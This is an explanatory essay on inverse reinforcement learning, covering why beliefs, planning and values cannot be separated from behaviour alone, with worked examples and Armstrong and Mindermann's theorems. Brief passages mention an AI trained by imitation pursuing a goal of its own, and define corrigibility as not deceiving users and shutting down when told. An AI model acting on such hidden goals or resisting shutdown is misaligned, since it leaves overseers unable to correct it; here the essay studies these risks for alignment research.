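# Separating beliefs, planning and values in human behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and learning from labelled examples

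## Behaviour, beliefs, planning and values: the basic concepts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent values from what it does. Economists and psychologists study closely related problems. IRL matters in AI safety because several researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values. It is difficult because values are only one of the causes of behaviour.

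Suppose a person walks to a café that has already closed, an example adapted from a post by Steinhardt and Evans on the AI Alignment Forum. She may want a coffee and not know that the café is shut. She may know the opening hours but have planned badly and set out too late. Or she may not care about coffee and simply want the walk. An observer would see the same behaviour in each case, but a helpful one would tell her the opening hours in the first, encourage her to leave earlier in the second and do nothing in the third. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an algorithm that assumes she knows everything about her situation will tend to infer that she wants the walk, because nobody who knew the café was closed would go there for a drink.

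### States, policies, rewards and planners

A state is a description of the situation at one moment: where the woman is, what time it is, whether the café is open. An action is something she can do in a state, such as turning left. It can be hard to tell what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine an airline pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in his head beforehand. A program that sorts video frames into "actions" therefore has an assumption about this built into it.

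A policy specifies what an agent would do in every state it could be in. It covers much more than any record of behaviour, since it includes what the woman would have done if it had rained. A reward function, which economists call a "utility function", formally represents the agent's values by giving each state or action a number for how much the agent values it. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the present situation (the café is open) and about what actions will cause (this street leads there).

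The planner is the procedure, flaws included, that turns a reward function into a policy. Different planners can turn the same reward function into very different policies. Suppose a visit to the dentist gives a person a reward of −1 today and 5 later, while staying at home gives 0. With a planner that takes all the consequences into account, she goes to the dentist. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a much cruder one, the greedy planner, which picks whatever action has the highest immediate reward. With that planner, she stays at home. An observer who assumed she was planning well would wrongly conclude that the later benefit matters less to her than avoiding the visit.

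In symbols, S is the set of states and A the set of actions, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π assigns an action to each state or, if the agent's choices vary, a probability π(a | s) to each action. A reward function R assigns a number to each pair (s, a). A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so that

p(R) = π

A split of the policy π is any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair a decomposition and prove that the equation alone rules out no reward function.

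Regret measures how much value an agent loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. Write V(π, R, s) for the total reward, counted by R, that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π. Then

Reg(π, R, s) = max over π′ of V(π′, R, s) − V(π, R, s)

For the person who skips the dentist, the best policy is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and hers is worth 0, so her regret is 4. But regret depends on the reward function. If healthy teeth are worth nothing to her, skipping the dentist is the best policy and her regret is 0. When a machine acts on her behalf, its regret is measured under her true reward function, even if the machine infers the wrong one and pursues it competently.

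### Where the beliefs go

Authors differ on where to put beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the ways in which people fall short of rationality, next to forgetfulness and limited planning, and their planner covers all of these. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, state beliefs separately. Their agent consists of a probability distribution over states (the beliefs), a utility function, a type and rate of discounting for future rewards, and a level of noise in its choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares IRL with its counterpart in econometrics, also keep beliefs apart, and treat the policy as a function of the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs. (Confusingly for anyone who reads both papers, p stands for beliefs in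 Rawat and Rust and for the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann.)

The two conventions describe the same behaviour. The equation is p(b, R) = π when the beliefs b are written separately, and p(R) = π when they are included in the procedure p. Writing b separately makes it easier to predict what the woman would do after reading the sign on the café door, because only b changes.

The line between a false belief and a planning fault is not always clear either. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who keeps forgetting her passwords and has to reset them. Standard models of belief handle this poorly, since people forget some strings of characters and not others. One could call it a gap in her beliefs or a failure to plan for her own forgetfulness. An IRL algorithm might instead infer that she likes resetting passwords, which is almost certainly wrong.

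### Inferring the reward function

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in the form most later work starts from, which is to find the reward function from observed behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They first described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, and found that there are a great many. The most trivial is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. To choose among these reward functions, they preferred those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

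The word "optimal" takes the place of the planner here. The formulation also leaves out what the agent could see, which bears on its beliefs. Russell had listed in 1998 three things that the observer has: measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the environment. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), repeat this list and then translate it into a Markov decision process, where only the policy and the workings of the environment remain. The omission matters little when the agent is a driver parking a car in plain view. It matters much more for the woman on her way to the closed café, because explaining her behaviour depends mostly on knowing what she could see.

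Ramachandran and Amir also replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer starts with a prior P(R), the probability of each reward function before any observation, and multiplies it by the probability of each observed action if R were the agent's reward function:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all reward functions turns the results into probabilities. We can multiply the probabilities of the individual actions because Ramachandran and Amir assume a policy that stays the same over time, so each action depends only on the state in which the agent takes it.

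The prior is openly a matter of choice. The other factors look more like something that data could supply, but no quantity of data supplies them. To say how probable an action is for someone with reward function R, the observer must first say how a person with that reward function acts, and that is a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann make the dependence explicit:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

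Until someone puts a probability P(p) on the planners, the left-hand side has no value.

### Noisy rationality

A perfect optimiser is an awkward planner to put into this formula. It gives probability zero to every action that is not the best one, so a single slip by the agent would rule out her true reward function for good. The usual replacement is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more probable but none is impossible:

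P(a | s, R) = exp(α × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α × Q(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′ available in s

In Ramachandran and Amir's version, Q(s, a) is the total reward under R that the agent can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The number α is the observer's confidence in her ability to choose well. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the best action. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exponential rule of this kind from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that assumes least beyond what the data require. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, that approach has since mostly replaced the earlier margin-based methods.

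Take a customer in a café that is open. Coffee is worth 2 to her and tea 1, and α is 1. The probability that she orders coffee is

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

With α = 3, the probability rises to about 0.95. It depends only on the difference between the two drinks' values, so adding 10 to both values doesn't change it.

An observer can also infer the customer's values from her orders. At first, the observer thinks it equally likely that coffee is worth 2 and tea 1, or the reverse. With α = 1, the first hypothesis has probability 0.73 after one order of coffee and about 0.95 after three in a row. If the observer instead assumes α = −1, which describes a customer who tends to pick the drink she likes less, the same three orders make it about 95% probable that she prefers tea. If the observer assumes that she believes the tea has run out, the probability stays at one half however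 many coffees she orders, because she would order coffee whichever drink she preferred. The prior and the orders are the same in all three cases; only the assumptions about her planning and beliefs differ. A planner with α = −1 is implausible for a café customer, but her orders alone don't rule it out.

The formula also depends on the agent's beliefs about the consequences of her actions. To compute Q, the observer needs the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and observers commonly use the true ones. This assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one.

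They also show that economists reach the exponential formula from a different account of the person. In the econometric models, she always chooses what is best for her, but part of her reward is hidden from the observer and varies from one occasion to the next. If that hidden part follows a type 1 extreme value distribution, which is bell-like, her choices look random to the observer, with the same probabilities as under noisy rationality. Ramachandran and Amir instead treat the randomness as error. For a single choice between drinks, no data can distinguish the two explanations. When our coffee drinker orders tea, she has made a mistake on Ramachandran and Amir's account, but on the econometric account she got what she wanted that day. So separating the planner from the reward function also requires assigning the noise in behaviour to one or the other.

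Noisy rationality handles bias less well, because bias does not average out over many observations. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who allows only for random errors must treat a year of daily smoking as strong evidence that this person values smoking. The resulting model may predict the person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about their values.

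### Behaviour and labels

In supervised learning, a program receives cases with answers attached, such as photographs with the names of what is in them, and learns to predict the answers for new cases. If the aim is to learn values, the answer is a person's judgement that an outcome is good or that one option is better than another. A labelled example is a case with such a judgement attached. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses data on states and actions, in which nobody has marked which actions served the person well.

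Records of behaviour are more plentiful than labelled examples. Steinhardt and Evans note that people have to produce labels on purpose, whereas almost any record of human behaviour, from website logs to history books, is potential data for IRL. Much of this data is hard to use, though. A video of two pilots shows only part of the aircraft's state, skips forward in time and is not divided into actions, some of which may be as slight as a nod. Logs of clicks and scrolling are tidier but cover only what people do at a screen.

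Predictions are easier to check when a program learns from labels. A developer can hold back some of the labels and count how often the program predicts them correctly. With IRL, a developer can hold back actions and test how well the program predicts them, but the reward function never appears in the data. As the smoker example shows, a program may predict actions well and still infer the wrong reward function.

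The same record of behaviour can also serve as supervised data if each action is treated as the "answer" to the state in which it was taken. This is imitation learning, which Rawat and Rust class as a form of supervised learning. It doesn't assume that the actions were good, and it produces a policy without a reward function. But the answers are what the woman did, which may not be what was good for her, so a program trained on them will also copy her walk to the closed café.

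A value judgement is a special kind of behaviour, but it still depends on the person's beliefs at the time and how much care she takes. Anyone who wants to learn values from people therefore faces three questions. When does the task require separating beliefs, planning and values, given that imitation does not? Do labels avoid the need for this separation, or does the same problem arise when people make judgements? And since no separation will be exactly right, which errors in it cause the most regret?

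## Deciding whether the split is needed: imitating people or improving on them

A system that only has to do what a person would do can copy her behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. Separating her beliefs, planning and values is necessary when the system is supposed to do better than her. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

Christiano starts from a plan for building helpful AI in which the system watches what the user says and does, infers what she wants, and acts on it. If the system has a model that correctly predicts her every action, and it acts as the model predicts, it will do exactly what she would have done, including her mistakes. That is good enough for matching an expert, but he expects that many important uses of AI will eventually require better decisions than any available expert can make. The system must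 then sometimes depart from the model's predictions, and the model's accuracy doesn't help it decide when.

Suppose an assistant plans the evenings of a man who phones his mother on three evenings out of ten and watches television on the other seven. If it imitated him perfectly, it would schedule three calls. To improve on his choices, it should schedule more calls if he watches television out of weakness of will, fewer if he calls mostly out of guilt and would rather stop, and the same number if he likes the mixture as it is. All three explanations fit his behaviour equally well, and the assistant has to adopt one before it can improve anything. That choice also determines which of his habits it leaves alone. This is why Christiano calls the error model, the account of which behaviour is mistaken, "the main affair".

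### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano poses a version of the problem with unlimited data and computing power, to show that a shortage of these isn't what makes it hard. In this "easy goal inference problem", the observer has the person's complete policy, a table of what she would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to produce a sensible description of roughly what she wants. Christiano thinks that nobody has made much progress on this in general, and that it remains hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

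One of his reasons is that current error models are crude. Some add random noise to the measurements of an expert's behaviour, while others, like noisy rationality, add it to the choices themselves. He argues that human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and that it's unclear what a flawless version of the same person would do. A principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what we mean by a person's values.

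Christiano also doubts that a model of human imperfections would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. A program can't learn such a model by the usual method of preferring whichever model predicts better, because several models of human error can reproduce the same policy. Cognitive science might one day provide an answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly posed. These are judgements, though Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that even a complete policy is not enough to identify a single planner and reward function.

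Christiano concedes that in narrow domains people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, which has been good enough so far. His example is driving from one place to another. The destination is usually plain, and an observer who treats small swerves within the lane as noise will rarely be wrong. He does not expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences extend well beyond any simple domain. If town planners keep approving car parks in the centre, a system meant to plan the next town better has to determine whether they value easy parking or have underestimated the traffic it brings.

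### Why better prediction does not settle the matter

A developer can't always find the right split by testing which one best predicts behaviour, because a wrong split can predict better. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who does dull work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A theory that she simply enjoys dull work predicts it every day and is right 99% of the time. The correct theory, that she works for the sake of the goal, can be right 100% of the time, but only if its details are also right. Suppose it includes a slightly mistaken idea of how she plans and wrongly predicts four days of rest. It is then right only 96% of the time, less often than the theory that has her values completely wrong. Longer plans make this worse, since with 999 days of dull work the wrong theory would be right 99.9% of the time.

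Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a finer measure would expose the wrong theory. Someone who is studying for an exam studies in a particular way, and a theory that includes the exam could predict this in more detail. The log score can reward such detail, because it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a theory gave to what actually happened. But the correct theory can lose on this measure as well. Suppose the enjoyment theory gives dull work a probability of 99% every day, while the goal theory is less sure of itself and gives 90% to what she actually does each day:

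Enjoyment theory: 99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 ≈ −5.6

Goal theory: 100 × ln 0.90 ≈ −10.5

The enjoyment theory does better because it has the higher score. With these invented numbers, the goal theory would score higher only if its daily probability rose above about 94.6%.

Steinhardt and Evans also point to a precedent in language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models with the trees built in. This is weak evidence, because it is one case from another field and predates today's large language models, but it is a reason not to assume that the deeper theory will predict better.

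The two theories make different predictions if a short cut to the goal appears. The enjoyment theory predicts that she will carry on with the dull work, so a developer who sees her take the short cut can reject that theory. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on predictions like this one, which are closely tied to the reward function. A system trained without such cases may "help" her by finding her more dull work. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the methods now commonly used to learn rewards from people tend to make the same mistake, giving a state a high reward because the person expects good things to follow from it, even if the state itself brings her no immediate reward.

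New situations help much less with Steinhardt and Evans's other example, Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. Perhaps he is in denial about what smoking does to his health, or is convinced he would relapse whatever he did. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL algorithms would fail to find his true values even with endless data from randomly chosen situations. Yet we would expect a good assistant not to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments. They deny that this is paternalism, because the assistant would be acting on Bob's values rather than someone else's.

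Steinhardt and Evans say that people judge whether Bob values smoking from their experience of addiction and their insight into what others want, which are hard to turn into formal assumptions. Asking Bob would help, but his answers are also behaviour, and are as much a part of his policy as his smoking is. If he says he wants to quit and then lights another cigarette, the observer has to decide which one reflects his values. Some researchers would give most weight to what he chooses after careful reflection, but that is also an assumption about when he makes mistakes.

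Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning values. Bob's case shows why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, since a friend may know that Bob wants to quit smoking without knowing which day he will next smoke.

### Doing without a split

Imitation needs no theory of mistakes, and it can go a little further than Christiano allows when he writes that a perfect model takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Zhang and colleagues, in *Transcendence* (2024), consider an expert who picks at random some of the time and otherwise picks the best option. Suppose there are four options and the expert picks at random 40% of the time. The best option then has probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and each of the others has 0.1. A program that has learned these probabilities and always outputs the most likely option will be right every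 time. This technique is called low-temperature sampling. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with showing that it also works with several noisy experts, provided their errors are uncorrelated and the training data covers every kind of case the program faces.

This procedure has its own error model, since it treats the rarer choices as mistakes, much as noisy rationality does. It removes slips but makes a bias worse. For example, if Bob smokes nine days out of ten, the cleaned-up copy of Bob smokes every day.

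Imitation also works badly when the machine's situation differs from the person's. Steinhardt and Evans note that software would never perform most of the actions in videos and books, and that it would be hard to improve a self-driving car by studying how people drove in the 1930s. Researchers also disagree about whether imitation is safe. Rohin Shah, who edited the series in which both posts appeared, lists several doubts in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*: people may themselves be unsafe, perfect imitation may be impossible, and training might produce a system that pursues some goal of its own. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, he adds that if safe systems can't exceed human performance, developers will probably turn for economic reasons to unsafe techniques that can.

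Copies of a person might achieve more together than she can alone. In one form of iterated amplification, which Shah's review covers, an overseer breaks a hard question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and a new system learns to produce the combined answer directly. Repeating this should yield increasingly capable systems without anyone writing down a theory of human error. But the first assistants must already be safe and must stay safe in combination, and Shah called it an open question whether every hard task can be broken up this way.

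Some systems only need to predict behaviour. One such system takes whatever action it predicts a person would approve of. It may represent her "values" in any way that improves its predictions, whether or not that representation is true. But it has no check on her approval, so if she would approve of a harmful action because she misunderstands it, the system will take that action. Researchers may also fit a model of values to behaviour simply to learn about human values. A wrong result is useful to them because it suggests that the model left something out.

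A quantilizer uses predicted behaviour to limit risk. It ranks the actions a person might take and picks one at random from the top fraction. As Shah's review explains, picking from the top fifth multiplies the person's risk of disaster by at most five, so a risk of 1% becomes at most 5%. If a developer applies the procedure again to its own output, the limit rises to 25%, and a third round pushes it past 100%, where it no longer limits anything. A quantilizer can therefore improve on the person only to a limited extent while keeping the risk bounded, and ranking the actions still requires some view of what is good.

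### Is an adequate understanding enough?

Shah doubts that AI systems will need a complete and exact account of human values. He would rather build systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and learn more as they go. People manage without a complete account themselves, since they are fairly good at working out what others want. An assistant that is unsure about Bob can avoid offering him cigarettes, ask him what he wants and change course if he objects.

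The system then needs to know only enough to avoid serious harm in the situations it meets, and its mistakes do less damage if people can notice and reverse them. Shah's review discusses "corrigibility", which roughly means that a system does not try to deceive its users, asks when it is unsure and shuts down when told to. None of this seems to require expertise in the domain where the system works. There is also some evidence that moderate errors are tolerable. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) found that under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

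The assistant still needs an error model, because it can learn from Bob's answers only if it has some account of how they relate to what he wants. Shah himself points out that making the assistant uncertain about the reward function doesn't remove this need. Once the assistant has taken in all the evidence, it will maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, and that average will be wrong if the assistant has misread the evidence. Shah writes in his review that such a system would come to share human values over time if everything were specified correctly, which he calls "a big if". For that, the true reward function must be among the candidates from the start, and the system must interpret behaviour correctly.

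An understanding that is adequate in ordinary life may also fail in extreme situations. Shah's review notes that people predict one another's values well only in normal situations, but powerful AI could put us in extreme ones, about which we would disagree much more. People also can't correct mistakes they don't notice. Shah's reply is therefore more convincing for an assistant whose effects people can see and undo than for a system that designs Christiano's city.

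### A guide by intended use

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes a spectrum from systems that learn a person's immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment, to systems that learn what she wants in the very long term and could keep pursuing it after her death. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah observes that narrow methods can produce the behaviour people want without explicitly representing their preferences. He adds that any method that scales to human intelligence will have to infer preferences, perhaps implicitly. The need to separate a person's values from her beliefs and planning grows as systems become more ambitious.

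| Intended use | Does it need a split? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people do in familiar situations | No | Accuracy on behaviour that the developer held back |
| Predicting what they do when new options appear | Often, though a split that predicts well may still have their values wrong | Cases in which rival theories disagree, such as the short cut |
| Doing a task as well as a person | No | Whether the machine has the same actions available and faces the same kinds of situation |
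| Doing it with fewer slips | Only the assumption that rare choices are the mistakes | Whether the errors are random or systematic |
| Doing better than people in a narrow domain | Yes, but a simple error model may be enough | Whether the consequences stay within the domain |
| Assisting someone who can correct the system | Yes, but a partial and provisional one | Whether she would notice a mistake in time to undo it |
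| Pursuing people's long-term goals without supervision | Yes, and a reliable one | Which assumptions the split rests on, since behaviour alone cannot confirm it |

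## What behaviour alone cannot settle

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong argues that even if people's mistakes are systematic, a program could not learn both the mistakes and the values from behaviour alone, however much it observed. Rohin Shah writes in a note at the head of the post that this cannot be done "without more assumptions." The proofs are in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, which also considers the most natural assumption to add, that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

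Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as Christiano does in his "easy goal inference problem". The observer already has the person's complete policy π, so it would learn nothing by watching her for longer. It also knows how her environment works, and only has to find a split (p, R) with p(R) = π. They assume that the policy gives one definite action in each state and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. A state may include everything that has happened so far, so the set-up is less restrictive than it sounds.

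### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. Their proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function, which they call the indifferent planner. The second half of their theorem is that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition. Observing π therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that cannot produce π.

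They describe the proof as trivial and connect the result with David Hume's argument that we can't conclude what ought to be from what is.

Suppose a woman eats a snack when she is tired and a salad when she is rested. Suppose also that a salad is truly worth 1 to her and a snack 0, however tired she is. The sensible split, meaning the one that people would judge to be right, has a reward function with these values. Its planner picks the better meal when she is rested and the quickest one when she is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other splits, which they call degenerate and which exist for any policy:

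- The reward function is zero everywhere and the planner is indifferent. She wants nothing and eats what she eats for no reason.
- The reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to everything else, and the planner is greedy. She wants a snack when tired and a salad when rested, and always gets what she wants.
- The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner is "anti-greedy", which means that it picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. She dislikes every meal she eats and chooses it for that reason.

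In symbols, the three splits are

(p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π)

Here p_π is the indifferent planner, p_g is the greedy planner, and R_π(s, a) is 1 if a = π(s) and 0 otherwise. A minus sign in front of a planner means that the planner reverses the sign of the reward function before using it, so −p(R) = p(−R). In the anti-greedy split the two minus signs cancel, so it produces the same policy as the greedy split.

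Negating both parts of the sensible split (p, R) gives (−p, −R), and the two negations cancel as before. Under this split, she prefers snacks to salads, but picks the meal she likes less when rested and still takes the quickest one when tired.

Suppose a system now plans her meals for two evenings, one when she will be tired and one when she will be rested. It chooses meals to maximise whichever reward function it has inferred.

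| Reward function the system serves | Tired evening | Rested evening | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | Salad | Salad | 2 |
| 1 for whatever she did | Snack | Salad | 1 |
| −1 for whatever she did | Salad | Snack | 1 |
| The true one, negated | Snack | Snack | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | Either | Either | Anything from 0 to 2 |

All five splits predict her behaviour perfectly, so no test of prediction can distinguish them. Their effects differ only when a system acts on them. A system that serves "whatever she did" copies her, which is no worse than leaving her alone. The system with the negated reward function harms her, because it takes away the one salad she would have eaten.

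### The bound of half the maximal regret

A cautious system might look for a policy that does tolerably well under every possible reward function instead of trying to find the true one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how well this can work when a machine observes its rewards through a channel that may be faulty. Their example is a household robot that registers full reward whenever it stands in the shower. The shower reading may be corrupt, but so may the reading for an alternative such as baking cakes, and the robot has no way to choose between them unless it knows something about how the channel fails.

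Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over to their own problem. The person's policy takes the place of the faulty signal, and her unknown planner takes the place of the fault. The argument pairs each reward function R with its negative. Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn under R and m the lowest, and suppose the system's policy earns v. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m and the system earns −v. Its regrets are

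under R: M − v

under −R: −m − (−v) = v − m

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. When R is chosen to make M − m as large as possible, that difference is the greatest regret any policy could suffer under any reward function, so the system risks at least half of it whatever it does.

With the two meals, M is 2 and m is 0. Serving one salad and one snack loses 1, half the maximum, whether the woman prefers salads or snacks. But this hedge assumes that her taste doesn't depend on how tired she is. If it might, a fixed menu could be wrong on both evenings and lose the full 2. Tossing a coin each evening keeps the expected loss to at most 1, and no policy can guarantee a lower one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example in which the reward may lie in either of two states. The best policy alternates between them and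 loses half of the attainable value whichever state holds the reward.

The bound concerns the worst case. The person's behaviour cannot rule out that a system will do this badly, but the bound does not predict that it will. Armstrong and Mindermann also call the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than the theorem's guarantee of half the maximum. That description can be accurate for a system that commits to one fixed plan, as the fixed menu shows.

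### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Results of this kind are common in learning theory, and the standard way around them is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but we expect 10 because the rule that gives 10 is short.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a split by its description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs a description of the object. A simplicity prior gives each split a probability that falls as K rises, typically in proportion to 2 to the power −K, so each additional bit halves the probability.

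Favouring shorter descriptions gives the sensible split little advantage over a degenerate one. Its reward function, "salad is better than a snack", is short, whereas a reward for whatever she did has to specify what she does in every state. But the sensible split as a whole has to contain that information too, because running its planner on its reward function produces her entire policy, including every odd thing she does. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, and a degenerate split is only a few symbols longer than that program.

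Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise with six operations, all of which should be short to write in any ordinary language:

1. Attach the zero reward function to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function.
3. Run a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
4. Negate both halves of a split.
5. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it.

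Operations 3, 5 and 1, applied in that order to any split, produce the indifferent split. Operations 3, 6 and 2 produce the greedy split, and adding operation 4 at the end produces the anti-greedy split. Operation 4 alone produces the negated split. A language is "c-reasonable" if none of these four conversions adds more than c bits.

Suppose the shortest split that fits the person's behaviour is 10,000 bits long and c is 50 (both numbers are invented). Converting it into a degenerate split adds at most 50 bits, so each of the three degenerate splits is at most 10,050 bits long and is among the simplest that fit. The same reasoning applies to the negated split, whose length is within c bits of the original's because negating either one produces the other and adds at most c bits.

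The greedy split is short, but it may be slow. To choose among fifty dishes, the planner would have to check each one against what the woman would eat, which means simulating her fifty times. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of complexity that add either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the programs. The indifferent split loses nothing under either measure, because it simulates her only once. For the greedy and anti-greedy splits, they sketch a proof that also assumes a planner can read the program for the reward function as well as its outputs. The planner can then detect a reward function of the form "1 for whatever π does" and run π just once.

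Armstrong and Mindermann also consider limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function. Neither limit helps, because the greedy split has a very short planner and the indifferent split has the shortest possible reward function. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long would exclude all three degenerate splits but still allow mixtures, such as a split that treats the woman as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the sensible split to be simpler than these mixtures.

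### What is proved and what is conjectured

The first theorem and the bound on regret are proved, as are the results about description length for any c-reasonable language. These results do not show that a simplicity prior would choose a degenerate split over the sensible one. They show that the degenerate splits are within c bits of the shortest split, which could still be the sensible one. Ruling this out requires the sensible split to be considerably longer than the shortest, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They don't formally define "sensible" (their word is "reasonable"), since a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

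They give three arguments for the conjecture. The first is that human bias is intricate. People will pay more for an item after being reminded of an irrelevant large number, an effect called anchoring. A sensible split has to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also implies a figure for the woman's regret in every state she could be in. In the degenerate splits these figures are trivial: always 0 for the indifferent and greedy ones, and always the same for the anti-greedy one. (A footnote in the paper gives that constant as −1 per step, but by the paper's own definition it should be +1.)

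This argument is weaker than it looks. The policy already includes how much more she pays for chocolate after seeing a large number. The sensible split adds the judgement that the number should have made no difference, and such judgements may not take many bits to write down.

The second argument is that people divide the same behaviour into beliefs, planning and values differently, so the split must contain information that the behaviour lacks. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can alter how people judge their own values. This is good evidence that a split needs information beyond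 the behaviour, but it is less clear how much, since picking one split from a million candidates takes only about 20 bits.

The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as indicative but not a proof.

The conjecture would be false if the shortest program for a person's behaviour worked by representing what she wants and how she pursues it. The sensible split would then add almost nothing to the program's length, and the degenerate splits would have to contain the sensible one to generate her behaviour. Nobody has ruled this out, but it seems unlikely if decisions come from many interacting processes, as Christiano argues. Someone would then still have to decide which of those processes count as her values.

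The result about the negated split is the more secure objection to relying on simplicity, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Its weakness is that two splits of "comparable" complexity can still have very different probabilities. Under a prior that halves with every bit, a difference of 10 bits makes one split 1,024 times as probable as the other. But the proof doesn't establish which split is shorter, and switching to another programming language can change the difference by more than 10 bits, so it would be reckless to use that difference to infer whether someone likes or hates salad.

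### How this differs from the older ambiguities

Researchers have known since Ng and Russell's paper that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when the agent plans perfectly. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide this ambiguity into two kinds.

Representational ambiguity comes from the choice of units and is harmless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which behaviour is best. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 for four states and the rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 describe the same preferences, just as dollars and cents can describe the same price. Amin and Singh also consider an agent with the same reward in every state, for whom all behaviour is optimal. No experiment can rule out that an agent is like this, so they require an algorithm to find the right answer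 only for agents whose rewards differ between states.

Experimental ambiguity arises because a single environment may not test the agent's preferences. A mouse that always turns left in a maze may be seeking the cheese or avoiding the light, and a psychologist can find out which by building another maze. The reward functions that remain possible are those that would make the observed behaviour optimal in every environment tested. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can change the workings of the environment at will, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward function up to its units. If only certain environments are available, choosing the one expected to reveal the most at each step comes close to the best possible result.

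Their proof needs an agent who acts optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption, so their ambiguity remains. Suppose the observer leaves a ready-made salad in the fridge, and the tired woman eats it. Most of us would conclude that she likes salad and had been too tired to make one. An observer who started by assuming that she wants whatever she does would just add that she wants salad when she is tired and one is ready. The greedy planner still fits her behaviour, as do the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. A complete policy already includes what she does when a salad is ready, so the theorem covers this experiment and every other one.

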